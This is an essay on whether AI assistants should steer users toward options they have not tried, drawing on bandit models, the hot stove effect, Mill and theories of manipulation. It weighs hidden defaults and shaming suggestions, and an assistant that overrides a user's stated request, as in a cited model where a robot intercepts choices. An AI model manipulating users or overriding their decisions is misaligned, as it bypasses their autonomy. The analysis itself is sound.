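# Whether AI assistants should steer people toward options they have not tried

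## What it means to steer someone toward the untried

AI assistants that order food, pick films or draft text for people need some idea of what those people like, and they get it mostly from past choices. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked in different ways whether an assistant should also push people toward things they have never tried. Most of the question arises in a simple case where an office worker has an assistant order her lunch and asks for the same lentil soup every day.

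An assistant that keeps ordering a user the same soup cannot tell from her order history alone whether the soup is her favourite. She may have worked through the menu over the years and liked the soup best, in which case the assistant is doing its job. Or she may have ordered it on her first day because it was at the top of the list, found it decent, and never tried anything else from that kitchen, including a curry she would like far more. The order history is the same in both cases.

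Most software assumes that people already know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that the standard methods for learning preferences from behaviour treat people as "noisily optimal", meaning that they have known, stable preferences and choose the best option apart from occasional mistakes. If so, choosing something often is good evidence of liking it. The assumption fails when people are still finding out what they like. The paper gives the example of someone trying out different ways to arrange a desk, whose robot helper treats each experiment as a settled choice and so infers the wrong preferences.

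### Revealed, stated and informed preference

A revealed preference is one that a person's choices show, and a stated preference is one that she reports. Her choices favour the soup. Ask her, and she will probably tell you that she likes the soup best, which would be honest and not much use if she has nothing to compare it with. Her informed preference is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts about the options, including what each is like to experience. If she has tried the whole menu, all three should agree. If she hasn't, her informed preference might be for the curry, or it might still be for the soup. (That second possibility is easy to forget. An untested favourite can be the right favourite.)

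The distinction matters because few people defend the view that satisfying just any preference makes a life go well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Theorists who base a person's good on her preferences usually correct those preferences first, though they disagree about how to do so.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defines informed preferences as the ones a person would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. He calls an actual preference that conflicts with them "mistaken". In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than A. Ron's informed preference is for A.

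In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described "cognitive psychotherapy," in which a person considers relevant information repeatedly and as vividly as possible to see whether a desire survives. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's case of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after this procedure. Brandt demanded less knowledge than Harsanyi did, since he required only available information, as Rosati (1995) observes.

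James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) gives a similar account, in which a person's good depends on the desires he would form if he appreciated the nature of their objects. One of Griffin's examples, which Harsanyi repeats, is Freud refusing strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. So an informed preference need not be for the most pleasant option. The office worker might know exactly how good the curry is and still want the soup, perhaps because she likes having one fewer decision to make in her day.

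In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) defines a person's good in terms of an idealized version of that person. For a person A, the idealized version, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. Among the theories that Murphy (1999) compares, only Railton's relies on second-order wants, or wants about what to want. It does so because A+ may have acquired interests of his own. A version of the office worker who had tasted every dish in the city might find the whole menu dull, but the office worker's good depends on what she would recommend to someone with the office worker's palate, budget and half-hour break.

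These differences affect what the assistant would have to supply. If available information is enough, a good description of the curry, its ingredients and some reviews might do. If the standard is complete and vivid knowledge, she must also know how the curry tastes to her, which she can hardly learn without eating it. Critics have questioned whether a fully informed self is a coherent judge at all, but even under a modest version of the standard, what someone keeps choosing can differ from what she would choose if she knew more.

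Railton also describes how trying things can bring people's wants closer to their interests. Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched abroad, craves a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and needs clear fluids. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to find some 7-Up, drinks several bottles, and wakes up feeling better. Over many trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, without ever working out why. Railton thinks that a similar process shapes human wants generally but is unreliable, because people may never have the experience that would correct a want, and someone can live a normal life without recognising some of his most basic interests.

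### Satisficing, exploration and exploitation

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the classic explanation of why someone might stop looking once they find an acceptable option. Economic theory had required people to put a value on every possible outcome of every option and choose the best. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complex, and he proposed a rule that takes less effort. People sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, look at the options one after another, and take the first satisfactory one. Economists now call this satisficing. His example is a man selling a house who has settled on $15,000 as an acceptable price. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next.

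Simon did not present this as a list of human errors, because searching takes effort and people generally don't know in advance how much it will take or what they will find. In two chess positions he tried, sixteen moves allowed roughly 10<sup>24</sup> lines of play, but looking for a good move instead of the best one cut the number to examine to fewer than a hundred.

Unlike selling a house, choosing lunch is a decision people make every day. According to Simon, when satisfactory options are easy to find, a person's "aspiration level", the standard that counts as good enough, tends to rise, which would eventually send the soup eater looking further. But he also allowed that easy success could narrow the set of options a person considers, and his model doesn't settle which would happen to her. Harsanyi, drawing on the psychology of learning, gives a reason to expect some persistence, because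 behaviour that brings satisfying results grows stronger through a largely unconscious process, with little or no deliberation. The soup eater could therefore keep ordering the same soup because it satisfies her, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

Near the end of the paper, Simon remarks that a chooser doesn't know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Economists call such things experience goods, which a person can judge only by trying them, unlike search goods, which a person can judge by inspection. Part of the benefit of trying an experience good for the first time is therefore information. Exploration means choosing an option to learn how good it is, at the risk of a worse result this time, while exploitation means choosing the best option known so far.

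The standard mathematical treatment is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Someone repeatedly chooses among options ("arms"), each of which pays a random reward with its own unknown average, and wants to do as well as possible overall. The usual yardstick is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. In the notation of Chan and colleagues,

$$\bar{R}(t) = \sum_k (\mu^* - \mu_k)\,T_k(t)$$

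where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, μ<sub>k</sub> that of arm k, and T<sub>k</sub>(t) the number of times the person has chosen arm k by time t.

Suppose the soup is worth 6 to her and the curry would be worth 8. Each soup adds 2 to her regret, so twenty soups add 40. If the curry would be worth only 4, trying it once adds 2, after which she goes back to soup. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of exploring because it assumes that one taste settles the matter. If she tries the curry on a day when the kitchen does badly, she may avoid it from then on and never learn her mistake, a bias known as the hot stove effect. She also can't count on learning without regret, because for any strategy she follows, there are bandit problems on which her expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices she makes.

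The two stories about the soup call for different help, and Chan and colleagues prove a version of this. If the person already knows what she likes, and picks her best option more often than any other, the assistant can order whatever she has asked for most, and its total expected regret stays finite however long the arrangement lasts. The same rule can fail when she is still learning and always asks for whatever has looked best so far. Their example has one option with a known average and one with an unknown average, like the soup and the curry. Once she and the assistant both settle on the known option in the same round, they stay there for good, because her caution and the assistant's deference reinforce each other. In some cases this happens with positive probability even though the other option is better.

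### Four strengths of steering

Steering is anything an assistant does to make a person more likely to try a given option. It varies in strength, which we can roughly measure by how much the office worker has to do to get her soup anyway.

The weakest form of steering is to offer something new when asked. She wonders aloud what else is good, and the assistant names the curry. This barely counts as steering, since she invited it, though the assistant still picks which dishes to mention. Clarifying questions may not help with a request like hers. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an essay in "a unique tone" but cannot say which tone when the assistant asks. The user works out what was missing only after seeing one draft that is too intimate and another that is too distant. Kim and colleagues also prompted two language models to help simulated users find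 out what they wanted. The model that responded with concrete options improved (its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%), while the one that mainly asked clarifying questions got worse (its score in drawing fell from 45.6% to 40.0%). The simulated users were given latent wishes from the start, so the result concerns how to uncover a wish and does not show whether real people have one to uncover.

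A stronger form of steering is to suggest an option unprompted and give reasons. Suppose someone asks for soup, and the assistant mentions that the curry is about as filling and uses spices she has liked elsewhere. She can keep the soup with one word. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) studies a simple version of this arrangement, in which a person sees an agent's suggestion before choosing, while both are still learning. It finds that people can do worse when paired with an agent that performs at their own level, while an agent slightly better than they are can help the pair do better than the agent does alone.

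Arranging the choice is an even stronger form of steering. The assistant ranks the curry first, or makes it the default, so that curry arrives if she taps "confirm" without reading. She can still change the order, but only if she notices and can be bothered. Unlike with a suggestion, she may have nothing to weigh, because the assistant need not give her a reason.

In the most extreme form of steering, the assistant orders the curry instead of the soup she requested. The basic set-up of Chan and colleagues' model gives a robot this power. The person requests an option, and the robot intercepts the request and decides which option to select. The model doesn't account for how much she minds being overruled. One of their proofs relies on the robot's power to override her. The robot reserves some rounds for trying each option, makes those rounds increasingly rare without ever stopping them, and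 otherwise selects whatever she has requested most. If she most often requests the option with the best average so far, the pair's average regret per round goes to zero. At lunch, she would get a surprise dish fairly often in the first months and hardly ever after some years, and would end up with her real favourite nearly every day.

### Teaching the person and teaching the system

In the design of recommendation systems, "exploration" can also mean gathering data on users, and the two meanings are easily confused. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes a personal chef who knows your five favourite dishes and serves nothing else. You are always satisfied, but you miss out on dishes you would have loved. This is the soup problem again, but the research the paper reports is mainly about letting the system gather data on its users. Over 600 people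 looked for a film to watch, with a panel of five recommendations beside them, and the researchers filled between none and all five of the slots with random films. With one or two random films, people reported no significant loss in how relevant, helpful or transparent they found the recommendations. With many, ratings fell and people interacted with the panel much less. The experiment measures how much exploration people will tolerate when its purpose is to improve the system, but not whether they learned anything about their own taste in films.

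The formal models differ in the same way. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person knows her own preference in every round, and the assistant sees only her actions. Her preferences may change between rounds, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so only the assistant learns, and nothing it offers can teach her what she likes. In Chan and colleagues' model, by contrast, the person does not know what the options are worth to her and learns from what she receives. The assistant never observes her enjoyment and has to guess at it from her next request.

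An assistant can learn about a person without her learning anything about herself, and the reverse can also happen. If the office worker ate that same curry for years at her last job and declines it when the assistant offers it, the assistant learns something about her but she learns nothing. If the curry is new to her and she eats it, quite likes it, and says nothing, she is the one who learns. An assistant's behaviour also depends on whether its designers assumed that the person already knows what she likes. Chan and colleagues compared assistants that could either act or let the person act. The one built for a person who was still learning first tried options on her behalf, then watched what she chose, then settled on its best estimate. The one built for a person who already knew her preferences skipped the first phase.

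The dispute over steering is about exploration that teaches the person something. An assistant could also suggest untried options so that the system can learn from the person's response. This may lead to better recommendations for that person later, but it could mean eating a mediocre lunch to improve someone else's software, and it would need a different defence.

Suppose an assistant orders a woman's lunch and could steer her toward a curry she has never tried. Those who favour steering hold that people often stop looking too early, and that an assistant able to show her something better should get her to try it. Critics concerned with autonomy and manipulation answer that her choices should come from her own reasoning, and that an assistant that bypasses it wrongs her even if she ends up loving the curry. Others object that steering is paternalistic because it interferes with her choice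 for her own good without her consent. A middle position would have the assistant tell her what she hasn't tried and why she might like it, then order whatever she asks for.

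## Why people may stop trying too early, and the case for steering them

The case for steering has four premises. For the office worker and her soup, they run roughly like this.

1. Her choices reflect only what she has sampled. The soup may have beaten every other dish she has eaten, but that is no evidence about the curry.
2. People stop sampling too early, and their mistakes lean one way. They are more likely to go on avoiding something good than to go on choosing something bad.
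3. An assistant can correct these mistakes cheaply, because it has the whole menu to hand and one lunch is a small stake.
4. She gains by her own later lights. Once she has tried more, she will herself judge that she is better off.

If all four claims are true, the assistant should get her to try the curry. Few people would deny that choices reflect only what a person has tried, so most of the argument is about the other three claims.

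### The hot stove effect

The main reason to expect people to underrate options more often than they overrate them is what Denrell and March (2001) call the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on even a cold one. Repeating what went well is enough to produce this bias, without any irrationality. Suppose someone tries an option whose quality varies. A good first experience may make her overrate it, but she comes back and soon finds out what it is usually like. After a bad one, she may underrate the option and stay away, so she gets no further evidence and the mistake lasts. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience creates a bias against risky and novel options.

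Suppose the office worker would like the curry 80% of the time, and she keeps ordering a dish as long as she has liked it at least half the time. There is a 20% chance that she dislikes the first plate and never orders the curry again. The possibility of unlucky runs later raises her total chance of dropping it to 25%. Suppose she would like a stew only 20% of the time. There is a 20% chance that she likes the first plate and wrongly concludes that the stew is good, but she then orders it again, and on average it takes a little over three more plates to put her off. Out of a hundred people with her tastes and her rule, about 25 would end up avoiding a curry they would have liked, while all of them would eventually give up the stew.

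If someone got those 25 people to eat the curry once more, 15 of them would go back to it permanently, which is a reason to steer them. But an assistant may know only that a diner dropped a dish, and diners drop bad dishes much more often than good ones. On a menu with equal numbers of curries and stews, four out of five dishes that a diner drops after one plate are stews, and she would enjoy a second plate of a dropped dish only 32% of the time. Denrell and March make the general point that people reject fewer good options when they adapt more slowly or remember less reliably, but also persist longer with poor ones.

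*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even if people never give up an option completely and just choose it less often. In one example, a learner samples an option twice, with payoffs that vary around an average of zero (the standard deviation is 1). If the two payoffs average above zero, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. The expected value of the learner's final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners finish with an average below the true one.

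We can see why by following a good start and a bad start of the same size. If the first two payoffs average +1, they add up to 2, which the learner then spreads over twelve samples, so the expected final average is 1/6. If they average −1, the learner spreads −2 over only three samples and can expect to end at −2/3. A bad start therefore counts four times as much as a good one. More generally, for a learner who takes k samples, then h more if their average is above the true one and l more if it is below,

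$$E[\bar{x}_2] = -\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs and the true average is zero. The bias is larger for options that vary a lot, and it fades as samples accumulate.

Denrell considers more careful learners, who update by Bayes' rule and so give a small sample only the weight it deserves. Their beliefs are right on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of them still end up too pessimistic. The average is right because the minority who are too optimistic are wrong by a wider margin.

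All this concerns options a person has tried at least once, but the office worker has never tasted the curry. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes how the effect could spread to things people have never tried. People tend to blame a bad experience on a single feature. If the office worker once disliked a dish that was both very hot and made with coconut, she may decide that coconut was the problem and avoid every dish that contains it, including a mild curry.

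To test this, Rich and Gureckis had 101 people play a beekeeper who decides which hives to harvest. The bees varied in four features, and only a particular combination of two made them dangerous. Honey earned players two cents and a sting cost them ten. One group learned what was in a hive only if they harvested it, while the other learned either way. In a later test, the first group made the right choice 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group had relied more on one-feature rules, which kept them away from some friendly hives. They didn't earn significantly less, though, partly because a few people in the better-informed group harvested almost everything and got stung. The first group, who could learn only by harvesting, had also explored more than the second at the start, so people don't simply neglect information, even if they later draw the wrong lesson from it.

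The evidence for the original effect is mixed. Rich and Gureckis say it has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single option. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of the research, presents the effect more confidently and cites a study of executives by Dittmar and Duchin. Executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the theory, but they may also have learned something true about debt. More direct tests of whether people try too little come from studies of commuters during a London Underground strike and of people who settled big decisions by a coin toss.

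### What one trial is worth

The hot stove effect indicates the direction of people's mistakes but doesn't show that they stop trying too early. As Denrell himself says, it makes little sense to keep sampling something that already looks much worse than the alternatives. Whether the office worker should try one more dish depends on what she might lose and gain by trying it.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a general version of this problem. Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. She knows the odds for each box but not its contents, and she must pay a fee to open one. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the best reward she has found. If she learns the contents at once, a box with fee c is worth opening when

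$$c < E[\max(x - y,\,0)]$$

where x is the unknown reward in the box and y is the best reward she has so far. The value of y that makes the two sides equal is the box's "reservation price". Pandora should open boxes in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop once her best reward exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

Because she can always fall back on what she already has, a disappointing box costs her only the fee, so uncertain boxes are more attractive than they look. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either of two technologies. The safer one will save it 100 or 55 with equal probability, and the riskier one will save it 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The safer one also costs less and takes half as long to develop. The firm should still start with the riskier one, because doing so has a slightly higher expected value (56.3, against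 55.9 for starting with the safer one).

Weitzman's model doesn't quite fit lunch, because it leaves out rewards that people collect while they are still searching, and the office worker has to eat every dish she tries. Her fee for trying the curry is therefore the value of the soup minus the expected value of the curry. Suppose the soup is worth 6 to her and the curry would be worth 9 with probability 0.3 and 3 otherwise. The curry's expected value is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8, so the fee is 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. If the curry turns out well, every later lunch is better by 3, which makes the expected gain 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 per later lunch. Trying the curry is therefore worthwhile in expectation if she has at least two more lunches after the trial.

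If the bad outcome is worth −10 instead of 3, perhaps because the curry might make her ill, the curry's expected value falls to −4.3. Trying it then carries an expected loss of 10.3, and she needs twelve later lunches to make up for it. The severity of a bad outcome doesn't affect a box's reservation price in Pandora's problem, because she never has to keep what is inside, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to eat the meal she tries.

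The case for trying things is much stronger when a choice comes up every day. With 200 lunches ahead of her and a bad outcome worth 3, the curry is worth trying if it has at least a 1 in 202 chance of being the better dish. If a bad outcome is worth −10, a chance of about 2.6% is enough. These figures assume that she is not averse to risk and would enjoy the two-hundredth curry as much as the first. If a good curry comes out badly one day in five and she gives up after one bad plate, the gain falls from 0.9 to 0.72 per later lunch, which still makes up for a loss of 1.2 by the second later lunch.

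But the claim that she gains, in her own later judgment, is true only on average. In the original example, seven times out of ten she eats a worse lunch, decides the suggestion was a bad one, and goes back to soup. If the assistant suggests five dishes with the same odds over a few months, the chance that at least one is better than the soup is 83%. A defender of steering has to ask her to judge the assistant over months, which people may find hard to do after a bad lunch.

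### Mill's experiments of living

So far the whole value of a trial has come from the lunches that follow it. John Stuart Mill gives other reasons for trying things in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), where he defends "experiments of living" and argues that custom should not settle how a person lives. The people who formed a custom may have had too little experience or may have misinterpreted that experience. Even if they interpreted it correctly, the custom may not suit a particular person. Even if it does suit him, he gets no practice "either in discerning or in desiring what is best" if he follows it only because it is the custom.

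Mill was writing about the pressure to live like everyone else, while the office worker orders soup only out of her own habit. Still, her experience of the menu may be too narrow, and if she orders by reflex she is hardly exercising judgement. Mill also thought that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others copied them, but that without those few human life would become "a stagnant pool". Weitzman similarly reasoned that a rare large success can justify many failures.

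None of this supports making anyone experiment. Mill wants people to test ways of life "when any one thinks fit to try them". He allows even an exceptional person no more than "freedom to point out the way", and says that compelling others to follow is inconsistent with their freedom and development. He grants that someone might be guided onto a good path without using his own judgement, but questions what such a person would be worth as a human being. An assistant that mentions the curry and says why she might like it is well within what Mill allows. An assistant that replaces her soup with curry gets her to try something new, but it also takes away her choice, which was much of what Mill valued.

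The hot stove effect gives supporters of stronger steering a partial answer. If a user turns down a curry because one bad meal taught her to avoid coconut, her refusal comes from the mistake the assistant is trying to correct, and a suggestion works only if she overrules her own belief. But the assistant could also explain why one meal is weak evidence, and she might then agree to try the curry.

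### Whether an assistant can correct the mistake cheaply

Other people already correct such mistakes without meaning to. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, people encounter things they would otherwise have avoided, either because their friends do them or because their bosses tell them to. If a colleague picks the restaurant, the office worker may eat a curry she would never have ordered. An assistant could introduce people to such things more often and choose from more options.

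An assistant could also let a person back out of a new option. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) recommends that apps with content feeds offer exploration in small steps, each "low-risk, reversible, and informative". A person who would never search for outdoor photography may tap an option labelled "Surprise me". That works well for photographs, which she can scroll past in a second, but she usually can't sample a lunch before ordering it.

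An assistant may not need to know a person's tastes to help her discover them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who learns her fixed tastes from experience while a provider chooses what she is offered. She in effect runs a regression to estimate how much each good contributes to her enjoyment. If her soup always comes with the same bread, she learns how much she likes the pair but can't tell how much of that is due to the soup. She learns the most when she is offered one good at a time. A provider who knows nothing about her tastes can still speed up her learning by breaking up combinations she has usually had together.

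The provider can use the same knowledge to keep her from learning. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider who doesn't know her tastes can slow her learning most by repeatedly offering bundles built around the goods she already consumes most. They compare this with Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows, which limited people's exposure to rival browsers. Whether an assistant widens her experience therefore depends partly on whether its owner profits when she sticks with the soup.

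Even without such a motive, an assistant may narrow people's choices. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that agents built on language models make people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. Some of its prompts gave the agent a person's past choices and asked for one new item the person would enjoy, which is very close to what a lunch assistant does. The assistant can suggest a dish that is new to her but that it also recommends to everyone else.

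Exploration may work better when the assistant knows more about the person. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) compared recommendations with and without exploration. When the system had ten items of a user's history, the versions without exploration won 51.7% of comparisons in one setting and 62.3% in another. With fifty items, the exploratory versions won 72.7% and 60.8%. The judges were language models standing in for users, so this is weak evidence about what people want. A long history is also useful only if it varies, since an assistant could learn very little about what else to suggest from fifty orders of lentil soup.

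### When stopping at "good enough" is rational

Someone might accept everything so far and still say that the office worker made no mistake because, as Simon pointed out, searching takes effort. In 1964 the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt described an "optimally imperfect decision". Conlisk (1996) explains in *Why Bounded Rationality?* that a person making such a decision refines it until a little more calculation would take as much effort as its expected benefit is worth. Reading the menu and asking around would have used up part of her lunch break, and the soup was fine. On this view satisficing is good economics, and anyone who complains about the curry she missed is ignoring the time and effort needed to find it.

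Conlisk points to a difficulty with this reply. To stop at the right moment, she would have to know how much effort lunch deserves, and that is often harder to work out than which lunch is best. She would then have to decide how much effort to spend on that question, and so on without end. Eventually she has to rely on habit or intuition, which can be wrong. Conlisk allows that people might learn the right amount of effort through practice, under rather delicate conditions, if they face a long series of problems that all deserve about the same effort. Lunch does come up often, but she can learn from practice only if she finds out when she has stopped too soon, and someone who never tries the curry won't find out. So the reply shows that stopping early can be rational, but not that it was rational for her.

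A defender of steering can also accept the reply in full. If the effort of searching is what makes it rational to stop, reducing that effort makes it rational to go on for longer. Suppose the effort of finding a promising dish herself counts as a loss of 2 for the office worker, on top of the 1.2 she expects to lose on the trial. She would then need four later lunches to make up the total of 3.2. If the assistant finds the dish with no effort on her part, two lunches are enough, so a person who was right to stop before she had an assistant may be wrong to stop now.

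The assistant makes much less difference when the bad outcome is worth −10. On her own, she would lose 12.3 and need fourteen later lunches to make up for it. With the assistant's help she would need twelve, because nearly all of the loss comes from eating the lunch.

The assistant might make a bad outcome less likely. If it knew her well enough to pick a dish with equal chances of being worth 9 or 3, the expected value would be 6, the same as the soup, and she would lose nothing on average by trying it. Chan and colleagues use the assistive bandit to study how far a partly mistaken assistant can do this. But if the dish does turn out badly, she has the same bad lunch however easily the assistant found it. With a bad film, she loses perhaps twenty minutes before she switches it off. If she moves to another city for a job that turns out badly, the months she spends there are most of what she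 loses, however quickly an assistant found the vacancy.

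## The objection from autonomy and manipulation

Critics concerned with autonomy think that steering can wrong the office worker even when it leads her to an excellent lunch. Suppose her colleagues love the curry, think she is in a rut, and agree to praise it, sincerely, whenever she can hear them. She orders it and it becomes her favourite. A month later, one of them lets slip that they planned this. She may be glad she tried the curry and still feel that they manipulated her, because she thought she had made up her own mind.

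These critics can grant that she ends up better off by her own later judgment, because she can approve of the curry without approving of how she came to eat it. Nobody is free of influence. The menu, the smell from the next desk and her friends' tastes all affect what she orders. The critics ask only that she be able to notice when someone is trying to influence her and decide how much weight to give it. If she had known about the campaign, she could have discounted the praise or chosen to try the curry anyway.

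### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about whether the colleagues manipulated her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them toward the manipulator's ends. In *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown (2026) retells their example of a leaked Facebook strategy document, according to which the company could tell from posts and photos when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "overwhelmed". An advertiser who reached teenagers at such moments would be influencing them in a way they couldn't see. The colleagues had kinder motives, but their plan also depended on her not noticing it, so on this account they probably manipulated her.

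Robert Noggle's rival account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to get someone to violate what the manipulator himself takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. He might try to make someone believe something he thinks is false, or feel guilty when he thinks they have no reason to. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, regards manipulation as an everyday wrong, common even among people who would never assault or steal from one another. On his account, the colleagues didn't manipulate her, because they thought the curry was delicious and wanted her to think so too.

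The two accounts also differ on pressure that everyone can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, constant nagging and threats to sulk among the tactics that one could reasonably call manipulation. None of these has to be hidden. Noggle can count a guilt trip as manipulation if the person behind it thinks the guilt is undeserved. Anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden has to say that a person who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has still made her own decision, perhaps for a bad reason.

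Neither account is generally accepted. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that the trickery account avoids counterexamples that seriously undermined its rivals, including the hidden-influence account, but rejects the trickery account too. We can still ask what each implies for the four forms of steering.

When a user asks for something new, suggesting a dish is unobjectionable on both accounts, provided the assistant chooses it for the reasons she would expect. If the assistant suggests a curry because the restaurant paid for the mention, the influence is hidden even though she asked for a suggestion.

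An unprompted suggestion is not hidden as long as the stated reasons are the real ones. Trickery is the bigger danger here, because reasons can mislead. The assistant might say that the whole office loves the curry when it knows of two people who do. Or it might hint that only dull people eat soup every day, which is perfectly open but tries to make her ashamed of something that its designers don't think is shameful. (Both accounts seem to need a manipulator with aims and opinions, and with software the designers are the obvious candidates.)

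The accounts have different implications when the assistant arranges the options. Someone who sees the curry at the top of the list will probably assume that it is popular or suits her taste. If it is there because she has never tried it, she doesn't know what is influencing her, and a label such as "new to you" would fix that. On the trickery account, the assistant may not need the label, as long as its designers think the curry is a good choice for her and aren't trying to mislead her.

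If a user asks for soup and the assistant orders curry, it may not be manipulating her. It hasn't tried to influence her beliefs, desires or feelings, and she will notice the switch when she opens the box. Yet this form of steering gives her the least say over her lunch. A critic who cares about autonomy therefore can't object only to manipulation, and must also argue that the assistant wrongs her by overriding a decision she has already made.

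The disagreement matters most when an assistant's designers have good intentions. Suppose the office worker avoids coconut because of one bad meal, as in the hot stove effect, and her assistant shows her appealing pictures of coconut dishes for several weeks until the aversion fades. If the designers sincerely think the aversion is a mistake, they are moving her toward what they take to be the right attitude, so this isn't trickery, but it is still hidden influence. The hidden-influence account is therefore more useful for arguing that an assistant can manipulate her even when its designers mean well.

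Arguing her out of the aversion also carries a risk. Another tactic on the encyclopedia's list, commonly called gaslighting, is to make someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. The case for steering gives the office worker a reason to doubt her judgement, since it implies that her favourite may depend on what she happened to try first. An assistant can help her judge the next dish better by explaining that one bad meal is weak evidence. But if it keeps telling her that she can't trust her own tastes, she might stop consulting them.

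*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. This seems right about a single lunch. A woman who eats curry once because an assistant set a default she didn't notice is as capable of running her life as she was before. But critics of manipulation can reply that reading someone's diary wrongs her even if it leaves her no worse off, and that manipulation may wrong her in the same way. Evidence about lasting effects would matter more for an assistant that arranges hundreds of her choices a year.

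Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Tricking someone into a lunch she enjoys would not meet the last condition, so the ban does not cover the kind of case the objection is about.

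### Authenticity and the desires people endorse

Brown is more interested in whether recommendations help people be themselves than in whether they are manipulative. He describes two dimensions of authenticity. The first, taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is volitional alignment, which means acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint lacks it. The second is self-understanding. People can't act on the desires they endorse until they find out what those desires are, or learn enough about themselves to form them.

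Brown argues that current recommender systems frustrate volitional alignment by design, because they depend on behaviour such as clicks, comments and viewing time. In a simplified scoring formula that he reproduces, a share counts ten times as much as a like. But the same behaviour can fit many different wishes. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may want more like it, may have found it eye-catching but think such videos waste her time, or may have looked up because her husband was talking to her.

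Brown argues that people don't endorse everything they do online, citing an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which participants could set screen-time limits that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. A system that learned from these people's earlier behaviour would have kept offering them what they were trying to cut down on.

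It is just as hard to tell from fifty orders of soup what the office worker wants. She may wish she were more adventurous but give in to habit every day at noon. Or she may be tempted by the curry but have decided that lunch isn't worth thinking about. Pushing her to try new things would serve a desire she endorses in the first case and frustrate one in the second. The objection from autonomy therefore doesn't always count against steering. If she has told the assistant that she wants to get out of her rut, making the curry the default would help her act on her own decision.

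Brown also thinks that unexpected recommendations can improve self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She had not asked for either. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let algorithms tell them what they feel give up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted a question, which House answered herself rather than deferring to them.

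A recommendation can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim in London whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one and starts to see less of her relatives. But the system is responding mainly to her neighbourhood. An explanation that "users like you" enjoyed the posts wouldn't help, because it doesn't specify whether "like you" means people who behave as she does or people who live nearby.

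So Brown wants recommenders that people can control and that explain their recommendations. He admits that control could undermine self-understanding, since House would probably never have requested the playlist that set her thinking. He proposes that the system describe the pattern it has found and ask whether the person wants more of the same. A lunch assistant could tell the office worker that people who order the same mild, filling dishes as she does often like the curry, and ask whether she wants to hear about dishes like it. This is close to the unprompted suggestion with reasons, and it would be hard to call it hidden or a trick.

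### When a recommendation is an experiment

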